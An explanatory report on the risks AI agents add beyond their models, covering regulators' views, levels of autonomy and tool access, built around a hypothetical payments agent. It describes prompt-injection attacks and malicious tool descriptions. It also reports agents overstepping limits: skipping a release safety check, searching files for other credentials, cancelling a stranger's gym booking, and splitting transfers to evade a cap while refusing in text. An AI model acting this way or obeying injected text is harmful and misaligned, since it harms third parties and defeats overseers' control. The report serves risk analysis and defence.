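# The risks AI agents add to those of the underlying model: autonomy, tools, identity, memory, chains of agents and speed

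## Model risk and what an agent adds to it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. The same model can also be used in a static deployment, where it only returns an output and a person or a fixed program decides what to do with it. For example, a bank has a static deployment if it asks a model to summarise a loan file, and an agent if it lets the model open the file, write to the applicant and change the loan record.

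A model that misreads a number will misread it whether it runs on its own or inside an agent, so some of an agent's risk comes from the model. The agent also adds risks of its own. Supervisors, security agencies and researchers disagree about what to call these added risks and whether they are new.

### The parts of an agent

There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges, but the list of parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a useful starting point. Even a simple application built on a language model has the model itself, standing instructions that set its role and limits, and sometimes memory, which is stored information the model can use later. An agent also has planning, in which the model writes out the steps a task needs, and tools, which are functions it can call to read from or change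 another system. Agents exchange messages with tools and with each other in standard formats called protocols. The operator adds controls, such as access limits, automatic filters and human approvals, and keeps logs.

These parts form a loop. The model receives the goal and its instructions and produces text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software runs that call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The model still produces only text, but software now executes some of it.

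### An invoice reader and a payments agent

A hypothetical furniture maker receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a month, worth $2 million in total. It starts with a static deployment, in which the model reads each invoice and advises a clerk to pay, query or reject it. The clerk checks the advice against the purchase order, the company's record of what it ordered and at what price, and then makes any payment in the bank's system. The model has no connection to that system.

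Later the company runs the same model as a payments agent. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, checks invoices against purchase orders, updates supplier records when details change, and releases payments from an account that usually holds $5 million. The clerk gets a list at the end of the day.

Suppose an invoice includes a line asking the reader to replace the supplier's bank details before paying. The model may follow that line as if the company had ordered it. This is called prompt injection, where a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The invoice reader has the same weakness, but it can only show a clerk bad advice, while the payments agent can change the bank details and send the money.

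*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The attacker does this through the agent's trusted account, so the logs look legitimate and detection comes late. The scenario is evidence of what the agencies think is plausible, but not of how often such attacks happen.

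When assessing an agent, it helps to separate the likelihood of harm from its severity, as the IMDA does with its risk factors. It lists the agent's level of autonomy and the complexity of its task under likelihood, because both make behaviour harder to predict. Access to sensitive data and the power to modify records go under severity. Access to external systems appears under both, which is reasonable because an outside system can feed hostile text to the agent, and the agent can also damage that system.

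Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how easily. The IMDA counts it as part of severity, but there is a case for assessing it separately. If the payments agent enters a $50,000 invoice twice in the company's ledger, the clerk can delete the duplicate in a minute. If it sends $5,000 to a thief, the money may never come back, so the second error is worse even though the sum is smaller. Dayos, an automation company included as a case study by the IMDA, also separated reversibility from severity when it planned an agent for its internal IT requests. For each type of request, it asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

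### What bank supervisors mean by model risk

Banks have for decades managed the risk of relying on models, and their supervisors have the most developed vocabulary for it. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, updated their guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences, which "may result from decisions made based on model output".

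The agencies assess overall model risk by considering a model's inherent risk in light of its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can quantify it, for instance by the size of the portfolio that the model affects. Purpose is what the model is for and is judged qualitatively, with a model that helps to manage financial risk generally ranking above one that does not.

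The terms fit the furniture company's invoice reader well enough, although the company is not a bank. The inherent risk is the model's tendency to misread a blurred total or miss a duplicate. The exposure is the $2 million of invoices the model advises on each month, and the purpose is deciding which bills to pay. The Federal Reserve and its partners add that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if someone misapplies it. They also want banks to look at their models together, since models depend on one another and may share a faulty assumption.

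In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Strictly, this excludes the payments agent, and also the invoice reader if it uses a language model to read. Applying SR 26-2's terms to language models is still sensible, but the agencies have not endorsed it. They left banks to choose suitable controls for such systems through their own risk management.

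On the same day, the OCC (2026) withdrew its 2011 model risk guidance and announced that the three agencies would ask for public information on how banks use AI. A contributor to *American Banker* objected, in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, that bankers now had to sort out the problems of agentic AI by themselves. Supervisors continued to ask about them. Reuters reported in June that examiners were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, CNA). By October, sources told Reuters, supervisors were asking specifically what limits a bank puts on its agents, how it approves their actions, and how it would shut them down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

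The OCC, one of the three agencies, has since filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners published on 4 November. The title uses the current US administration's term for AI. The framework deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 left out, and it creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC says in it that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

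### A test for added exposure

The OCC's comparison changes both the model and the deployment, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from each. A stricter test is to hold the model fixed, change one feature of the deployment, and see which harms appear or grow. Added exposure is any harm that becomes possible, more likely or larger when the same model runs as an agent instead of in a static deployment.

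A company's payments agent might let one invoice in 500 through its own checks with a wrong amount, which makes two a month. If a clerk must approve every payment and catches nine errors in ten, two or three wrong payments go out in a year. If the company drops the approval and changes nothing else, 24 go out. The harm is then ten times as frequent, though the model is exactly as accurate as before.

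The result depends heavily on the clerk. A clerk who approves everything by habit and catches one error in ten already lets about 22 wrong payments through each year, so removing that approval adds very few more. A nominal check is therefore a poor baseline. The OCC has the same concern, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*: clicking a button does not amount to oversight, and a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does.

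Changing the agent's tools has a different effect, because it can allow harms that the invoice reader could not cause at any error rate. If the agent can edit supplier records, and nothing else changes, one false edit can misdirect every later payment to that supplier, including payments a person makes by hand. The power to release money also makes the worst case larger, because the agent can draw on an account with $5 million in it, while the invoice reader could only give bad advice about the invoice it was reading.

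Six features of a deployment are worth varying in this way.

- Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps and acts without a person's approval.
- Tool access settles the agent's action-space, meaning all the actions it can take given its tools and its permissions on them.
- Identity is the account and credentials under which the agent acts, and the link from them to a responsible person.
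- Memory is information the agent stores and uses in later steps or sessions, such as a note that a certain supplier's invoices never need checking.
- A chain of agents exists where one agent uses another's output or gives it work.
- Speed matters through the response time, which runs from the first harmful action until someone or something stops the agent.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and some static deployments have a little of them (many chatbots have memory). They also don't vary independently in practice. For example, autonomy without tools produces only more text.

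Holding the model fixed is hard in practice. A company that moves from using a model for advice to letting it act will often buy a newer model, and the vendor may update the old one without much notice, so a before-and-after comparison in a real firm will usually mix the effects of changing the model with those of letting it act. The test also counts the added risks but not the benefits. An agent that compares every invoice with its purchase order may catch overcharges that a tired clerk would miss, and a company deciding whether to use one should count those too. They don't cancel the added exposure, because the overcharges it catches and the payments it misdirects are different events with different remedies.

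### Is it a new kind of risk?

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), who write about model risk in finance, make the strongest claim that agents add a new kind of risk. *Recursive Governance* argues that "Agency Risk" is a category of its own and proposes a formula for scoring it. They trace this risk to four causes: an agent can take different routes to its answer on identical requests, it chooses its tools as it runs, it can hand work to other agents, and its underlying model can change on a vendor's schedule. They expect errors to spread from agent to agent, reasoning to shift while outputs look stable, agents to take harmful actions before any human review, and institutions to be unable to attest truthfully to what their agents are doing.

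Not all of these causes pass the test. A vendor can change the model under the invoice reader as easily as the one under the payments agent, so that cause adds no agent-specific risk by itself. Language models' outputs also vary without an agent, but in an agent the variation affects the choice of actions, and two identical invoices might lead to a payment in one case and an edited supplier record in the other. Agents do introduce the choice of tools at run time and the handing over of work. Narayanan and Nagaraj are most convincing on tools. Any scheme that examines only outputs would rate two equally accurate systems the same, even if one can read a trading system and the other can write to it.

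The IMDA takes nearly the opposite view. It calls the risks familiar, because agents inherit the flaws of software and those of language models, which include bias, data leaks, prompt injection and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods). But these flaws show up differently in agents. A hallucination may be a plan that can't work or a call to the wrong tool, rather than a wrong sentence as in a chatbot. The IMDA is not wholly consistent, since it writes elsewhere in the same framework that agents "bring new risks". It says that whether systems of many agents pose qualitatively different risks is still being studied, which seems the right level of confidence.

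The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies treat the security of AI agents as part of ordinary cyber security. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should protect agents with the methods they already have, such as least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), layers of defence, monitoring and incident response. But they warn that autonomy and complexity can amplify conventional risks, and that governance designed for human staff does not always carry over to agents. The OCC takes a similar view. It says examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, though using AI can "introduce, amplify or modify" risks in the categories that banks already have.

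Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are addressing different questions. The IMDA and the security agencies are mostly classifying causes and harms, and they are right that few of these are new. Thieves were sending companies false bank details long before language models existed. Narayanan and Nagaraj are mostly asking whether existing procedures would notice the trouble in time, and a bank can lose money in a familiar way through a path that its model validators never examine. The two sides do disagree about the remedy. A separate category would give the risk an owner and its own records, which is useful if neither the people who validate models nor the people who secure systems now cover it. It could also produce a new committee and register while the payments agent keeps excessive permissions that the existing principle of least privilege would have removed.

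### Does model risk already cover it?

A defender of SR 26-2 could reply that it needs no new category even for the procedures, because exposure and purpose depend on how a model is deployed. Turning an invoice reader into a payments agent changes its purpose and makes it more important to the business, so its materiality rises and it gets closer scrutiny. The Federal Reserve and its partners also recommend further analysis and a review of existing controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. On this reading, the framework is sound, and the footnote only delays applying it until the technology settles.

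Much of this is right. It shows that model risk management looks at more than the mathematics. Narayanan and Nagaraj overstate their case a little when they say the old framework has no vocabulary for risks that depend on a system's connections. SR 26-2 has at least the beginnings of one in its remarks on use and on dependencies among models.

An agent adds to model risk because the model itself chooses which actions to take. The usual explanation is that the definition of model risk places a decision between the output and the harm, and that an agent removes this decision. That explanation is incomplete, because lenders have long let a credit score approve or refuse applications with no person involved, and the score still carries model risk. There, a fixed program makes the decision. Someone wrote it in advance, it can only approve or refuse, and a validator can examine both outcomes before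 the first customer applies. In the payments agent, the model can choose any action its tools permit, in an order nobody wrote down. It might edit a supplier's record to clear a mismatch that was blocking a payment. No one at the company listed that edit as a decision the model would inform, so no one assessed what would follow if it were wrong.

The measure of exposure has a related gap. The agencies' own example of a measure is portfolio size, and by that measure the furniture company's exposure is unchanged, because its invoices still come to $2 million a month. But the system can now reach the whole $5 million account and every supplier's bank details. A bank could close this gap by measuring what a system can change as well as the value of the decisions it informs. The OCC's examiners may already be moving that way. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*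 (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig interprets the framework to mean that examiners may weigh a system's autonomy, the scope of its permissions and the reversibility of its actions, and may look more closely at payment agents.

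## Autonomy: deciding and acting without approval

An agent can be highly capable without having much autonomy, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs in the background all day and nobody looks at its sums, it has high autonomy, although it can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback can do far more but has less autonomy.

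The IMDA makes the same distinction with two axes, action-space and autonomy. Autonomy depends on how closely a person is involved and on whether the agent's instructions set out a procedure or let it use its own judgment. In the IMDA's example, a software engineering agent with a large action-space and little autonomy can browse the web and change files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. An agent with a small action-space and more autonomy is free to read any file to diagnose a fault, but it can't change anything.

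Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much the agent can change in its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity is how hard the agent's goals are to break down and pursue, and generality is the range of areas it can work in. Efficacy is close to action-space. Their scale for it sorts environments into simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) and physical (the agent handles objects). A payments agent fits this scale badly because it moves real money with no person in between and handles no physical objects. They accept that the scale may need adjusting for particular uses, and an agent that can empty a bank account probably belongs near the top of it.

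Goal complexity affects how dangerous autonomy is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest plan length as a rough measure of goal complexity, and their highest grade covers agents that can interpret underspecified objectives. Autonomy can lead to harm through both long plans and vague goals.

### Five levels

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and takes its own levels for AI agents from Feng and colleagues. Their scale has five levels, each with a different role for the user. Feng and colleagues change only that role and hold the model, the tools and the user's request fixed, so the scale isolates autonomy, as the test for added exposure requires. The furniture company could build its payments agent at any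 of the five levels.

| Level | The clerk's role | The payments agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and asks the agent to look up an order or fill in a payment form. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the day's invoices, and the clerk can take over any of the agent's work. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the payment run, and asks the clerk for advice, such as which disputed bills to hold. |
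| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or when a payment meets a set condition, such as exceeding $10,000. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the bills. The clerk can read the log and switch the agent off. |

The agent described earlier, which sends the clerk a list at the end of the day, is at level 5. It would have the same tools and access to the same $5 million at any level.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents in sealed environments and for tasks so complex that a person's involvement would introduce errors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also advise against full autonomy unless the agent's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and it reliably does what people want.

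Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever the model's ability, but their proposed method for measuring autonomy doesn't quite fit this claim. An evaluator would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add help until it reached a required accuracy, and classify it by how much help it needed. A very capable agent would be rated level 5 even if its developer made it ask before every payment. The method therefore measures how much autonomy an agent could handle, and someone would need to inspect the deployment to find out how much it has.

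### Errors over many steps

An agent that works alone for longer has more chances to go wrong. If a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the task, then the agent succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 99%, it succeeds at a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

This applies only when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the invoice reader checks batches of 50 unrelated invoices with a 1% error rate, it makes an average of one mistake every two batches, and that mistake doesn't affect its advice on the other invoices. The IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that hallucinates an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little stock. In a static deployment, a person would read that figure before ordering and might notice the error.

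The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally risky, but real tasks vary. Suppose nine tasks in ten are routine, with 99.9% reliability per step, and the tenth is difficult, with 90.9%. Average reliability is still 99%, but the agent now completes about 86% of its 50-step tasks, because errors are concentrated in the difficult ones, which make up about 70% of the failures. Variation between tasks always pushes the success rate above the formula's estimate. It also means that failures repeat. A model that misreads one supplier's unusual invoices will probably misread them every month, and a second check by the same model may miss the same error.

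One mistake in a task can also make the next more likely. This doesn't change the chance of finishing without any error, since the task has already failed after the first mistake, but it can make the damage much worse.

Agents can correct some of their own errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step catches and repairs 80% of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and it completes 90% of 50-step tasks. But to correct an error, an agent needs some sign that something went wrong and a way to undo it. A programming agent that writes faulty code often gets an error message and can try again. If the payments agent sends money to a thief, it gets the same confirmation from the bank's system as when it pays a supplier. Suppose it repairs 80% of its errors on 45 steps and none on the five that release money. It then completes 87% of its tasks, and those five steps cause more than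 a third of the failures.

Persistence helps an agent finish more tasks, but it can also take the agent past limits its user wanted to keep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, some of which began with an ordinary obstacle. In one, a safety check failed before a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. In another, the agent couldn't log in to a system, so it searched through files for other credentials.

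### Filling the gaps in a goal

People leave things out of their instructions because they expect the listener to know what they mean. An agent has to guess what is missing, and at high levels of autonomy it acts on its guess before anyone reviews it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a piece of software. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked it to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager and finds it hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving taken too far.

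On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a man in Australia had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to book gym classes. The agent got him places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, he asked the agent if there was a way to move up. It found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and successfully cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. When the man asked it to put the person back, it couldn't.

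Accounts of the case differ. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the man took first place on the list. According to the agent's own message, which Tom's Hardware quotes, he moved from fourth to third, which is what removing one person would do. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while the other two say he asked whether it was possible. If he only asked a question, the agent treated it as permission to act. Even if he asked to be moved up, he hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone.

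The booking software was partly to blame. IBTimes UK explains that the underlying system didn't enforce the limits members saw on the website, and that a person could have exploited the same flaw by hand. But a model that could only give advice would have had to describe the flaw to the man, leaving him to decide whether to push a stranger off the list. The agent found the flaw and used it in one step. It called the cancellation a test, but it ran the test on a live system with another person's place.

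The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded by calling the behaviour specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut or loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. It recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people or their services. This is a single incident, so we can't infer from it how often agents do this.

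### What approval catches

ASD's advice works only if people read what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, can lead them to approve requests without reading them. So can approval fatigue, which sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying attention.

Anthropic's post on building auto mode, a feature that replaces most approval requests with an automated check, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that the figure had reached 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them.

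An experiment in the August post is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work, and once in each session the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is the pattern expected from approval fatigue.

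These testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode, which gave it a commercial reason to publish the result. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

A clerk who did no better than Anthropic's testers would stop only about three of the payments agent's 24 wrong payments a year, so removing the clerk's approval would add little exposure. Three is only a guess, because checking invoices is a different job from checking code, but a company could measure how often its clerks catch wrong payments by planting a few false invoices.

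Users also change an agent's autonomy, which Feng and colleagues treat as the developer's choice. In Anthropic's August figures, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An agent designed for level 4 can therefore run much closer to level 5, while the developer's documents still describe it as level 4.

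People are also letting agents work alone for longer. A separate 2026 study by Anthropic measured Claude Code's turns, the periods it works before handing back to the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A later Anthropic report put average use of the tool at 20 hours a week, so even rare long turns add up to a lot of unsupervised work. All these figures come from one company's programming tool, and programmers may be quicker than other workers to trust an agent.

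Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports from the same study of turns that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. This may be a better use of their attention, as long as they can tell when to step in and do so in time. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over.

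Software can do some of the checking. Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to review the agent's riskier actions before they run, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company showed its testers. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences between the users or their tasks.

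The automated check does worse on overeager actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent, for example because the user had approved a similar action before. The company concedes that users who carefully review every action may be worse off with auto mode, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

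People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. This favours asking for approval only on decisions that matter. Dayos, the automation company in the IMDA's case study, did something like this with its IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of them alone, with an audit every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

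Someone still has to decide which actions need approval, and Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can do this reliably. The gym agent treated its cancellation as a test, so it might not have asked for approval first. It is safer to have ordinary software block certain actions, such as changes to a supplier's bank details, until a person approves them. The IMDA recommends enforcing approvals this way where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

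### Do better models remove the risk?

A more reliable model reduces the risk from compounding errors. If reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, an agent's chance of completing 50 steps correctly rises from 61% to 95%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

The choice of model also affects how well an agent resists outside attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test programming agents against 72 prompt-injection scenarios. With approvals and extra safeguards off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results suggest that two agents with similar autonomy can carry very different risks because of their models. They are weak evidence about which company's product is safer, because Anthropic paid for the tests and the tests left out the protections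 that each company builds into its own browser tools.

Overeager behaviour is a different problem, because the agent may be doing its task well. The gym agent needed some skill to find the flaw in the booking system, and a weaker model might have replied that the class was full. Anthropic's August post describes a similar case at the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before the automated check stopped it.

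An agent that completes tasks more reliably may therefore still overstep. A test that scored the gym agent only on the man's place in the queue would have counted the cancellation as a success.

A more capable model may judge better what its user has allowed, and so attempt fewer unauthorized actions. But each attempt is more likely to succeed. If a new model attempts half as many unauthorized actions as the old one but is three times as likely to succeed at each, it completes 50% more of them.

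As models improve, people also leave them to work on longer tasks. Anthropic advertises auto mode partly as a way to leave its newer models running for hours on large tasks, and on 22 October it announced that the feature would become the default in most of its Claude apps. If a company gets a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step and gives it tasks ten times as long, the agent will fail about as many of its tasks as before. At 99.9% reliability per step, an agent completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, which is also how often it completes a 100-step task at 99%.

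## Tool access: what the agent can read and change

An agent's tools determine how much damage its mistakes can do. The IMDA describes an agent's action-space by the systems it can reach and what it can do in them. It helps to distinguish whether the agent can only read or also write, whether the systems are internal or external, whether anyone can undo its actions, and whether it can use only a fixed list of functions or a whole computer.

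### Describing an action-space

The payments agent can only read purchase orders, but it can change supplier records and move money out of the bank account. Write access is usually more dangerous than read access, because reading doesn't change the system.

The IMDA divides the systems a tool can reach into sandboxes (sealed environments that can't affect anything else), the organisation's internal systems, and external systems. Reading and writing are harder to separate with external systems, because even a request for information sends some text out. If the payments agent looks up a new supplier with a credit-checking service, it has to send the supplier's name, and it may also send the bank details and contract terms. *ToolMinimize* (2026) calls this over-sharing and describes it as the most pervasive of the privacy threats it lists for agents. Over-sharing can do harm even when the service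 works correctly, because the service's operator can keep the extra data.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. A company can undo a deletion if it keeps backups. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking couldn't restore it, even though booking looks like the reverse of cancelling. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so an agent with read-only access may still do permanent harm by showing what it read to the wrong person.

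If the payments agent has five functions, the company can work out the worst that each could do. A computer-use agent operates a computer and browser directly by clicking, scrolling and typing, and the IMDA notes that it can take any action a person could take with them. On the bank's website, it might add a new user or raise the payment limit, even though nobody wrote a function for either. The account it logs in with and the websites it visits limit what it can do.

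### From the model's text to a changed record

Suppose a timber supplier sends the furniture company an invoice for $4,200 and the agent decides to pay it.

1. Software gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments, which are the details a call must include.
2. The model produces text that names the payment tool and fills in the arguments: supplier 118, $4,200 and the invoice number.
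3. Software checks that the call has the right format and that the agent may use the tool, then sends it to the bank's system.
4. The bank's system makes the payment and records it.
5. Software returns the confirmation to the model as more text, and the model picks its next step.

A misleading description enters at step 1. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which an attacker can exploit by publishing a malicious tool. According to *MalTool* (2026), such an attack works only if a user installs the tool, an agent selects it and its code does something harmful, and a well-crafted name and description make the first two more likely. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) cites studies in which padding descriptions with keywords drastically changed which tools agents used. Descriptions can also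 mislead by accident. For example, if a description doesn't mention that changing a supplier's address also clears the supplier's other details, the model has no reason to expect it.

The model can choose the wrong tool at step 2, for example by releasing a payment it should have scheduled for next month. It can also choose the right tool but get an argument wrong, for example by entering $42,000 instead of $4,200. Leaving an argument out can be just as bad. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked the model DeepSeek V3.2 to check a single setting on a computer system. It found the value, then made a second call that left the setting's name blank, which requested the entire configuration.

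At step 3, software can easily catch a badly formatted call, but a payment of $42,000 instead of $4,200 is still correctly formatted. To catch that error, someone has to write a rule that compares the amount with the purchase order. With the invoice reader, the clerk enters each payment by hand and may notice a wrong amount while typing it. The permission check can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, so an attacker can use an approval that should have lapsed.

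Tools therefore let the model's errors affect other systems. Tools that read email or web pages also expose the model to text written by strangers.

### Refusing in text and acting through tools

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they do most of this training and testing on text. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that the training doesn't fully carry over to tool calls, and that a company therefore can't expect an agent to refuse everything its model refuses in a chat.

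*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the payments agent. It tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, by asking them to transfer money under a policy that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to avoid the cap. The models received the same prompts with and without a transfer tool, and nobody tried to trick them.

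Without the tool, Llama never suggested breaking the policy, and Mistral suggested it in at most 18% of cases for any type of request. With the tool, Llama broke the policy or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests with ambiguous wording, such as calling the transfer an internal correction. Mistral obeyed the policy on plain requests but disobeyed it on 76% of the ambiguous ones. In one example, a model refused to move $2,000 when it could only write text, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool.

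The design closely follows the test for added exposure because it changes only the tool access. But a model without a transfer tool couldn't have made the transfer anyway, so its refusal is weak evidence that it would have followed the policy if it had the tool. Both models are also old, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use in five open models, with requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. For each harmful request that a model refused in chat, they gave it a matching request with tools available. The share of these matching requests that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The two models refused similar shares of harmful requests in chat (67% and 75%), so a company that chose the one with more chat refusals would have picked the one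 with the higher rate of unsafe tool calls.

The requests with tools also named specific tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording. Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, and found that an internal signal associated with refusal weakened in four of the five models when tools were present. When they restored the signal to its earlier level, most unsafe calls still went ahead in four of the models, so the weaker signal can be only part of the explanation.

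Cartagena and Teixeira tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs across six regulated fields. Most runs involved requests for forbidden data, some disguised with common tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They recorded each model's final reply and the tools it had called. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its reply in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. Claude did this in 7% of the runs where it refused. Instructions to check that each action was authorized made this less common, but the six models still did it in 219 runs.

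Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The tool calls came before the final reply, so a model may have looked up data, recognised the problem and then declined to reveal it. Recognising the problem after making a payment wouldn't help, because the money would already have gone. The tools were also simulations that returned whatever a model asked for, while many real systems would have rejected some of the calls.

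A model can also look safe because it rarely uses its tools. A payments agent that never accessed the bank account would make no forbidden payments, but it couldn't pay any bills either. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time.

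### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of text, with labels that mark where each part comes from. The model has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear, and the labels only make it less likely to follow one from the wrong source. It lacks the strict separation between commands and data that ordinary database software can enforce.

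An attacker can try to steer an agent just by putting instructions where it will read them, such as in an email, a product review, a comment in a file or an advertisement on a web page. The model receives these instructions along with the rest of its text, and may choose its next tool call to serve the attacker. Tool results can also contain instructions, so a compromised tool can steer an agent that never reads email or the web.

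Even a read-only tool can expose an agent to instructions that an attacker has placed in the content it reads. The harm those instructions can do depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent can also access private data and send messages, the attacker has a way to steal that data.

Users may not notice an attack, because they mostly see the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

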